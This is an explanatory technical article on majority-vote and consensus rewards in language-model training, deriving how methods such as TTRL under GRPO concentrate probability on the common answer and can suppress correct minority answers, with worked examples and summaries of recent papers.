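# Training toward consensus and the loss of useful minority reasoning in machine learning

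## Agreement as a training target, and the argument against it

A consensus-enforcing objective rewards a language model during training for giving the answer that most samples, raters or models give. Developers use such objectives when they have no answer key. Checking a proof or a medical judgement takes an expert's time, while counting matching answers takes only computation, and the most common answer is right often enough to be useful. Critics worry about the questions where it is wrong. A minority answer, meaning any answer given less often than the most common one, is sometimes correct, and a model that learns to agree with the majority also learns to stop giving it.

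A developer can train a model on agreement among its own samples by asking it the same question many times and treating the most frequent final answer as correct. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) lists earlier uses of this vote: filtering solutions for the model to imitate, building pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and computing a reward, as in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). In the paper's own method, CANON, a frozen copy of the model is given a solution that reached the majority answer and then guides the model's writing word by word. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses agreement among human raters. Developers fit a reward model to many people's choices between responses, and a response that most raters would pick tends to score higher than one that a few would strongly prefer. Developers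 can also have several models discuss a question and train them on the answer they settle on.

### How reward changes a policy

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y|x), for a response y to a prompt x. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives one response per prompt. Sampling draws each token according to its probability, so it can give a different response each time. The probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that end in it.

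A model might answer a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, where B is correct. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the answers spread, where p is the probability of each answer. It is 1.49 bits here and would be zero if the model always gave the same answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single response is correct, so pass@1 is 30% and pass@10 is 97%. The model usually fails this question on a single try, but someone who could recognise the right answer would almost certainly find it among ten responses.

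Reinforcement learning samples responses, attaches a number to each (the reward, r) and adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded responses become more likely. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximising reward and nothing else makes the policy collapse into a degenerate distribution. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a term that charges the trained policy for departing from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before training. The objective is then

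$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the first term is the average reward of the policy's responses and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the same responses, of log(π/π_ref), the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained policy makes a response than the reference policy does.

This objective has an exact solution. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ that holds the total probability at one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

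$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\log \pi(y|x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for π(y|x), and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

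Rewarding the example's most common answer gives A a reward of 1 and B and C a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the weight of A grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, before the division by Z. A ends at 88%, B at 7.2% and C at 4.8%. Entropy falls to 0.64 bits, and pass@10 falls from 97% to 52%. With β = 0.1, the probability of B, the right answer, falls to about 0.003%, and the chance that ten samples contain it is about 0.03%. The ratio of B to C stays at three to two in both cases because the formula shrinks all unrewarded answers by the same factor, whether they are right or absurd.

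Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. Under this interpretation, rewarding the model's own most common answer is odd because the evidence comes from the prior, so training counts the same opinion twice.

Some developers omit the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains tool-using models on mathematics, does so to encourage exploration. Without the penalty, a policy maximizes the example's reward by always answering A.

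Nobody computes the optimum directly for a real model, because the possible responses are far too many. Training approaches it in small steps, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives response i the score

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

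The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this score depends only on how a response compares with others to the same prompt. If six of ten responses give answer A and receive a reward of 1, while the other four receive 0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each A response scores +0.82 and each of the others scores −1.22. The update then makes the A responses more likely and the others less likely. If all ten give answer A, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero.

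### The argument in steps

The case against consensus training runs as follows.

1. Rewarding the most common answer raises its probability.
2. Probabilities sum to one, so the other answers together lose exactly what the common answer gains.
3. Some of the answers that lose are correct, or valuable for another reason.
4. Once an answer has become too rare to turn up in the samples, training no longer scores it and cannot bring it back.

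Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the common answer gains must come from other answers. The closed form shows that the reward raises the common answer's probability for every positive β, unless the policy was already certain. A real run, however, takes a finite number of noisy steps and may stop well short of the optimum. Neither point establishes which answers lose probability. If a model's minority answers are mostly arithmetic slips, then training mostly removes those slips, and losing them does no harm.

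Researchers would have to count how often the majority outvotes a correct answer, and the count will differ between models and subjects. Counting outvoted valuable answers is harder, because an unusual hypothesis may be worth having before anyone knows whether it is true.

The claim about recovery is partly arithmetic and partly empirical. An answer with probability q is missing from a whole group of G samples with probability (1 − q)^G, which is 72% at q = 1% and G = 32, and a missing answer gets no score. But the answer's probability never reaches zero in the closed form. A network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one problem can raise the probability of an answer to another, even if no sample contained that answer.

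Gkountouras and colleagues found signs of this. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on its own majority answers to 83 unlabelled competition problems, and its average single-sample accuracy on them rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. After training, the model solved problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, and its majority vote became more accurate on benchmarks with room for improvement. The 32 failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't already solve a problem, since a model with a 5% success rate has about a one-in-five chance of failing 32 times in a row. The improved vote is stronger evidence, because concentrating probability on existing majorities would not change the vote. But accuracy fell on questions where the majority was confidently wrong, as the argument predicts. CANON also supplies far more guidance per response than a bare reward does, so its results may not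 carry over to training with a bare reward.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it establishes a loss on some questions but not an overall loss. A developer who trains on majority answers may lose a few rare correct answers but gain many more elsewhere. The size of that gain depends on how often majorities are right.

### Why majorities are often right

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the standard demonstration that choosing a model's most common answer can improve accuracy. Their method, self-consistency, involves no training. It prompts a model to write out its reasoning, samples many solutions, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. They argued that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one right answer, whereas faulty lines of reasoning are less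 likely to reach the same answer. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 74.4% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, against 56.5% with greedy decoding. On the algebra questions of AQuA, it improved from 35.8% to 48.3%. All four models in the study improved, and the smallest, UL2-20B, improved least, from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length, and accuracy barely changed (74.1%). The model gave right and wrong solutions about the same probability. Counting how often an answer recurred therefore provided information about correctness that the probability of any single solution did not.

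The mathematics behind such votes is much older. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analysed a group that chooses between two options by majority, one of them correct. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of his jury theorem: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently, there are exactly two options, and everyone votes for one. If each of n voters, n being odd, is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

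$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If five voters are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. That is the sum of the chances of exactly three correct votes (34.6%), four (25.9%) and five (7.8%). With 25 such voters the majority is right 84.6% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

By the same formula, adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer each voter already leans towards, even when that answer is wrong. If five voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right in only 31.7% of cases. With 25 voters the figure drops to 15.4%, and with 101 to about 2%.

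Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers, which helps voting because the right answer can win without an absolute majority. If 30% of samples are right and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote over many samples will almost surely return the right answer. But if 40% of samples share one wrong answer, the vote will almost surely return that answer instead.

### Samples from one model as voters

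Errors cluster in repeated samples from the same model. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) sampled 24 solutions per question from each of three open models on three mathematics benchmarks and grouped the solutions by final answer. The samples fell into a few groups, which they call reasoning basins. Qwen3-4B, for example, averaged 2.3 distinct answers per question on GSM8K. A basin may contain quite different lines of reasoning, since only the final answer defines it. Majority voting picks the largest basin, which is the most stable but not necessarily the most accurate. Cai and colleagues conclude that the samples are not independent.

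Wang and colleagues, however, describe their 40 outputs as sampled independently, and both descriptions are right. For a fixed question, each draw comes from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. Across questions, the draws tend to be right or wrong together, because they all depend on how the model interprets the question, including any misreading it is prone to. The jury theorem applies with the model's average accuracy as p only if the draws are also independent across questions.

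Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 80% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of five independent voters, each right 60% of the time on every question, would be right 68.3% of the time. A majority vote of five samples from this model is right 94.2% of the time on the easier half and 31.7% on the harder half, for an average of 63.0%. With more samples, the vote increasingly settles on the model's most likely answer to each question. Accuracy therefore approaches 100% on the easier half and zero on the harder half, and overall accuracy falls toward 50%, ten points below that of a single sample.

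*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the general formula. If the correctness of any two votes has correlation ρ, the share of correct votes among N has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1+(N-1)\rho\right),$$

which approaches p(1 − p)ρ, and not zero, as N grows. The correlation in the constructed case is one sixth, and by this measure even a million samples are worth no more than six independent votes. Cai and colleagues' figures for larger samples fit the pattern. When they raised the number of votes on GSM8K from 24 to 56, accuracy stayed the same for one model and slipped by 0.15 and 0.38 points for the other two.

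Polling different models reduces the correlation between their errors but doesn't eliminate it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language-model judges provides as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

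Majority voting can improve accuracy even when classifiers' errors are correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers built on the same model, each with different input. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, higher than any of the three alone.

ARBITER also counts correct answers that lose the vote. The last column below gives the number of questions where the majority answer was wrong but the correct answer was among the model's five most common.

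| Model | Benchmark | Questions | Greedy answer correct | Vote of 24 correct | Right answer outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.7% | 91.8% | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 63.3% | 78.5% | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 500 | 41.6% | 51.6% | 73 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.7% | 94.5% | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 79.6% | 94.8% | 4 |
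| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 500 | 71.4% | 69.2% | 46 |
| Phi-4 | GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9% | 96.1% | 35 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 87.8% | 92.6% | 17 |
| Phi-4 | MATH-500 | 500 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 42 |

Over all nine rows, the majority was right about 5,400 times and outvoted a right answer 393 times, or roughly once for every fourteen correct majorities. The ratio is much worse on the competition problems of MATH-500, where Llama-3.1-8B had 73 outvoted right answers to 258 correct majorities, and where Qwen3-4B's vote did worse than its single greedy answer. Some of the 393 are probably lucky guesses, since the MMLU questions are multiple choice and a model that guesses 24 times will often hit the right letter without reasoning.

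Some correct minority answers exist, at least for small models on school and competition mathematics, but they are hard to pick out. Most of the methods that Cai and colleagues tried for overruling the majority did more harm than good. When Qwen3-4B reviewed its own solutions, for example, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.69% to 93.10%. A more cautious rule worked. It keeps the majority answer unless further attempts by the same model, prompted with short interpretations of the rival answers, favour the runner-up strongly enough to outweigh the original vote. Over the nine rows, the rule turned 78 wrong answers right and 35 right answers wrong, a net gain of 43 questions. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend consensus as the default. A training method that rewards the majority has no such rule and treats all 393 outvoted answers as errors.

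### What disagreement is worth to an average

When the predictions are numbers, the worth of disagreement has an exact expression, the ambiguity decomposition, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995 for ensembles (groups of models whose outputs someone combines). Let M models predict f₁ to f_M, let f̄ be their mean and y the truth. Then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

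The squared error of the mean prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. This follows from writing each member's error, f_i − y, as (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y), then squaring and averaging. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

Suppose three models predict 8, 10 and 15, and the truth is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, an average of 9.67. The mean prediction is 11, and the models' squared distances from it are 9, 1 and 16, an average of 8.67. The squared error of the mean prediction is 1, which is 9.67 − 8.67.

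For a given average error, then, a group's combined prediction is more accurate when its members disagree more. Disagreement isn't good in itself, though, because a wild prediction raises the members' average error as well as their spread. The identity also holds for squared error and does not carry over unchanged to votes between discrete answers.

Suppose we now train all three models toward their consensus until each predicts 11. Their mean is as accurate as before, but the models' average squared error falls from 9.67 to 1, so anyone who consults just one of them gets a much more accurate prediction on average, which is the aim of consensus training. However, one model predicted exactly 10 before training and none does afterward, so no method of choosing among them can recover the right value.

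## Majority-vote reward on a single question

The majority-vote reward gives a sampled response 1 if its final answer is the most frequent in its group, and 0 otherwise. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based test-time reinforcement learning on this reward. They train a model on a benchmark's questions without showing it the answers, then test it on the same questions. For each question, training repeats five steps.

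1. The model writes 64 responses, usually at temperature 0.6. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens.)
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 responses, to save computation, and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
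4. GRPO turns the rewards into scores and adjusts the model's parameters.
5. The next time the question comes up, the changed model writes 64 new responses and votes again.

Because of the fifth step, the label can change during training. If the model has become more likely to give an answer, that answer is more likely to win the next vote.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, but its score on the science questions of GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Averages can hide what happens to a question on which the vote is wrong, so it helps to follow one question through the loop.

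### Repeated updates

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the effect of each update. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer key or a checking program normally decides the reward.) They start from the KL-penalised objective and its exact solution, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. The reward has only two values, so the factor exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for every response with the majority answer and 1 for every other response. If p is the majority answer's total probability before the update and p′ its probability after, then

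$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A full update trains the policy to the optimum, with the policy from before the update as the reference. Each full update therefore multiplies the majority's odds by e^(1/β).

Suppose a question has two candidate answers. The model gives the right one 40% of the time and the wrong one 60%, and β is 1. The odds of the right answer start at two to three, and each full update divides them by e, about 2.72.

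| Full updates | Right answer | Wrong answer | Chance that ten samples include the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 80.3% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 27.9% |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if the 60% answer had been right, the same three updates would have raised accuracy from 60% to 97%. He and colleagues call the process sharpening, because training moves probability toward the answer the model already favours.

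The decline past the first row of updates depends on resetting the reference each time. If a developer keeps the untrained model as the reference throughout, and the majority answer stays the same, the penalty grows as the policy drifts. This limits the loss, because the optimum stays where it was after the first full update, with the right answer at 19.7%. But Zuo and colleagues write their objective without a penalty, so only small training steps delay a complete collapse onto the wrong answer.

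He and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for the repeated process. It has two assumptions:

- Majority stability: every vote during training elects the same answer as the first vote. They note that this holds when the number of samples is large enough.
- Effective learning: the majority answer's probability rises at every update.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the majority answer converges geometrically to 1 by the theorem, at rate e^(−1/β), so in the limit the model never gives any other answer. In theory, the responses that end in the majority answer keep their original proportions to one another. If one line of reasoning to that answer was twice as common as another before training, it still is afterwards.

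Real training takes one gradient step per vote, which moves the policy only part of the way to the optimum. He et al. account for this by placing the actual new probability between the old one and p′. The geometric rate is then the fastest possible, and a real run may be much slower. The second assumption is also too weak to support the conclusion. A probability that went from 60% to 65%, 67.5%, 68.75% and so on would rise at every step but never pass 70%. For the probability to reach certainty, the steps must also not shrink too quickly.

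### What more samples can fix

The first assumption depends on the number of responses in the vote. On the 60:40 question, the right answer wins about 4.0% of 64-sample votes outright by chance and ties in another 2.7%. A developer could make these chance results rarer by sampling more responses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these accidents from a deeper kind of error. They consider a question with two possible answers and a policy that stays fixed while it produces the samples. Let B be 1 if the policy's most probable answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote over m samples elects something other than the most probable answer. The chance U that the vote is wrong is then

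$$U=(1-B)\,V+B\,(1-V).$$

V measures sampling variation, and it shrinks fast as m grows. If the policy is right with probability ρ on each try, V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). B measures bias and does not depend on m. The error is V when B is 0 and 1 − V when B is 1, so more samples reduce the error in the first case and increase it in the second.

By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of 65 samples is wrong 5.1% of the time for a model that is right 60% of the time, but 94.9% of the time for a model that is right 40% of the time. The large vote makes the labels consistent in both cases, but consistently wrong in the second. Smaller votes are noisier, so they sometimes reward the right answer even in the second case, although a five-sample vote still rejects it about two-thirds of the time.

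Across a set of questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the policy's most probable answer is wrong, provided no question is too close to a tie. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the trained model's error that includes this share as a separate term, which neither more samples nor more questions can reduce.

The model also can't detect the problem from its own responses. When Wang and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of 83 competition problems from a small Qwen model, the groups of responses ranged from nearly unanimous to badly split. A split group suggests that another draw might produce a different majority answer. But 31 matching answers out of 32 look the same whether they are right or wrong, so Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally identify the bias without outside information.

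The bound applies to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it doesn't carry over to GRPO. The split of the vote's error does carry over, because it concerns the label rather than how training uses it. But the 50% threshold no longer applies when there are more than two possible answers.

### How GRPO scores dissenters

If a share v of the group supports the majority answer, the mean reward is v and the standard deviation is √(v(1 − v)). GRPO's scores are therefore

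$$\hat A_{\text{supporter}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{dissenter}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

At v = 0.9, each supporter scores +0.33 and each dissenter −3. If only the dissenters were correct, a reward based on an answer key would give each of them +3, and GRPO would push hard to make their responses more common. The majority-vote reward gives them −3, so GRPO pushes equally hard to make those responses less common.

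In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose having a proof checker test the elected answer, and warn that the majority-vote reward can cause entropy collapse under GRPO as a false consensus strengthens. The group size limits the dissenter's negative score, which would otherwise grow in magnitude without limit as v approaches 1. The score is most extreme for a lone dissenter among G responses, at −√(G − 1), or −5.57 in a group of 32.

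Dissenters become rarer as each one's penalty grows. Their penalties total G√(v(1 − v)), and the supporters' positive scores add up to the same amount.

| Vote share v | Each supporter | Each dissenter | Total on each side, divided by G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 31/32 | +0.18 | −5.57 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | no dissenters | 0 |

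So the penalty per dissenting response grows while the group's combined push toward the majority shrinks. A push that always points toward the majority is enough to cause collapse under GRPO, even without an exploding penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push fade more slowly. Without it, the last column would be v(1 − v), or 0.03 at a vote share of 31/32, so GRPO pushes a nearly unanimous group almost six times as hard as the raw rewards would. In the simplest model, with two answers, one parameter for the log-odds between them and plain gradient steps, the minority's share under GRPO falls roughly as one over the square of the number of steps. That is slower than He and colleagues' geometric rate. Zuo and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales steps by the size of recent gradients and so partly cancels the slowdown.

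### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. tested whether training mostly makes a model's already likely answers more likely. They picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on each problem for 100 epochs, with eight responses per update. They tracked whether each copy's greedy answer was correct.

In 22 of the 25 cases, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct, but it made the model more confident in that answer. In two of the other three cases, the greedy answer went from wrong to right, and the highest-scoring of the eight samples was usually right. In the third, the greedy answer went from right to wrong, and the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong.

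These runs rewarded the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which favors text the model is confident in, rather than agreement with a majority vote. He and colleagues argue that confidence rewards and vote rewards sharpen a policy in the same way, but the experiment is good evidence for amplification only under a confidence reward, and indirect evidence under a vote reward. The greedy answer may not be the most common one, and where the two differ, a vote would pull the model toward the common answer. The sample is also small, and three changes in 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Finally, tracking the greedy answer does not show how much probability a correct minority answer lost, which would have measured the loss directly.

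### The extinction window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through TTRL runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the easier AMC, and MATH-500. As in the original method, each vote used 64 responses and each update used 32. They used no KL penalty.

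One of their measures is the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It can be computed without an answer key. If majorities were stable, as He and colleagues assume, the flip rate would be zero throughout training. In the runs, it rose early and later collapsed as the votes settled. The models' accuracy curves diverged only after this collapse.

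Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win the vote on problems the model will end up getting wrong, the correct-answer extinction window. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer won at about 58% of steps on these problems at the start, and at almost none by the last third of training. The share of correct responses fell from 41.1% while flips were frequent to 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems.

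The curve had to end low because it covers only problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, which partly explains its downward slope. The high starting level is more informative because it means the right answer was often winning the vote on problems the model later got wrong.

"Extinction" is slightly too strong a word, because a model that gives the right answer to a question 3.3% of the time will still produce it at least once in about two-thirds of groups of 32 responses. In those groups, GRPO penalizes the right answer for differing from the majority, which makes it rarer still. Lin and colleagues found that problems which had degraded rarely recovered.

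To count gains and losses, they compared each problem's share of correct responses over the first three saved checkpoints with its share over the last five. A problem counts as "degraded" if its share began at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points, and as "learned" if its share rose from below 15% to 50% or more. It counts as "always right" if its share began at 70% or more and ended at 60% or more, and as "always wrong" if its share began below 15% and ended below 50%. Two further categories cover problems that began in between.

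| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Degraded | Learned | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AMC | 20.6% → 31.3% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2024 | 4.7% → 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 63.0% | 20.2% |
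| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC | 43.6% → 52.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 48.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 6.4% → 15.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 76.7% |

An AIME set has 30 problems, so 3.3% there is a single problem.

On MATH-500, only 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's problems degraded, while its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its starting point, since 74.4% of the problems were in the always-right category and the vote reinforced correct answers. Just 0.4% of problems counted as "learned", a category limited to those the model could barely solve at first, so almost all of the accuracy gain came from other problems. Lin and colleagues treat those gains as sharpening rather than real learning, but the gains still help someone who asks the model only once.

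The paper reports that 21.6% of problems degraded and 0.7% were learned across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, a ratio of 31 to one. Llama accounts for most of the degradation. It had 269 degraded cases on MATH-500, out of about 343 in total if the pool counts each of the 530 problems once per model.

Llama's accuracy on that benchmark rose by eight points even though it got worse on more than half the problems. The definitions partly explain this, because they take the starting level from the first three checkpoints, after training had begun, rather than from the untrained model. If the model solved a problem 30% of the time before training, 80% at the early checkpoints and 50% at the end, that problem would count as degraded despite a net gain of 20 points. If many problems followed that course, average accuracy could rise while most of them degraded.

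But this can't be the whole explanation, given Lin and colleagues' other figures. Llama's accuracy on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, so its average final accuracy on them can't have been above 37%. Even if every other category ended at the highest accuracy the reported figures allow, accuracy across all 500 problems would be about 31%, far below 52.1%. The two figures can hardly describe the same model at the same point in training, and the 52.1% most likely comes from an earlier checkpoint, before most of the damage.

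Other researchers got better results from the same model on the same benchmark. Zuo and colleagues report a rise from 43.9% to 61.6%. Wang and colleagues (2026), who used somewhat different settings and scored only the final checkpoint, report that TTRL raised Llama from 40.3% to 57.4%. Zuo and colleagues set training to 10 episodes for MATH-500, while Lin and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, so longer training may explain some of the difference. The 53.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of TTRL's usual effect on a small model, though it shows how badly a run can go.

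The degraded problems also don't fit the theory of sharpening on a single question. By definition, the right answer had at least half the responses at the start. Its share fell by 63 points on average, so it must have started with an average of at least 63%. A right answer with that much support would lose a 64-sample vote between two answers only about 1% of the time, and the theorem predicts that its share should climb toward 100%. Instead, its share fell, apparently soon after training began. Across the three models, Lin and colleagues found that a wrong answer already held at least half the responses on roughly 70% of degraded problems during the early phase of training. They suggest that the pressure to optimise hard problems erodes performance on easier ones. This is plausible because every update changes parameters that all the questions share, so a false consensus on one question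 can damage a correct majority on another.

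## Majority-vote reward when many questions share one model

When Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and the average single response after training was right more often than the vote had been before training. If training had sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, each question's most common answer would have become its only answer. The vote's accuracy would then have stayed the same, and average accuracy would have ended up equal to it.

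Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that such a gain requires information to move between questions through the parameters they share. A model that learns on one problem to finish its solution and mark its answer clearly will do the same on others, even if the answer it practised on was wrong, so this information need not be mathematical insight. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with true labels, the share of responses in which a program could find a final answer rose from 67% at the first step to 84% at the eighth.

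### Learning from wrong votes

He and colleagues tested an extreme case. They sampled 64 responses to each of a large set of competition problems and picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of the responses. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems, using votes of eight samples. At a few early steps the right answer still won one or two votes, but after 100 steps it won none, as the single-question account predicts. The model's accuracy on other questions, from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, still improved.

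A smaller experiment of theirs suggests the same thing. They trained on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. The reward was again confidence rather than agreement. Those two problems were also the ones that had been corrected in the earlier single-problem runs, so their answers were probably easy to change.

### How much a question's own label matters

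A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which to change the model. GRPO computes a gradient for each question and adds them up over a batch. When the majority answer is right, the vote and the true label give the same rewards and so the same gradient. The batch gradients from the two kinds of training therefore differ only by the sum of the gradient errors on questions where the majority is wrong.

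Wilson and colleagues measured how much a question's own gradient changes the model's output on that question. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along that gradient changed the output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question for two Qwen3 models, and 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a batch size of 64.

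These percentages understate the effect of a question's own gradient on its output, because the measure grows with the square of the step size. A step ten times smaller produced about a hundredth of the change. After taking square roots, the effect of a question's own gradient is between 3% and 9% of the whole batch's effect. The other questions still dominate, but less so in small batches. In batches of eight questions, a question's own share ranged from 3% to 30% before taking square roots. In the single-problem experiments of the previous section, the question's own gradient was the only one.

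In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the complete majority-vote update would raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of these questions, even though each question's own label was wrong. If this held throughout training, most correct minority answers would become more likely under a reward that scores them as errors. However, the estimate covers only one small step, and the other 18% of questions showed no such increase.

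### Shrinkage and misdirection

To see when wrong labels do harm, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_{\perp}.$$

The number s is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true-label step that the vote fails to deliver. Training with shrinkage resembles training with a smaller step size. The vector E⊥ is the misdirection, which moves the model somewhere the true labels would not. If R is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_true, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

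$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}},G_{\text{true}})=\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+R^2}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the updates point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. As long as s is less than 1, only misdirection can lower the cosine below 1.

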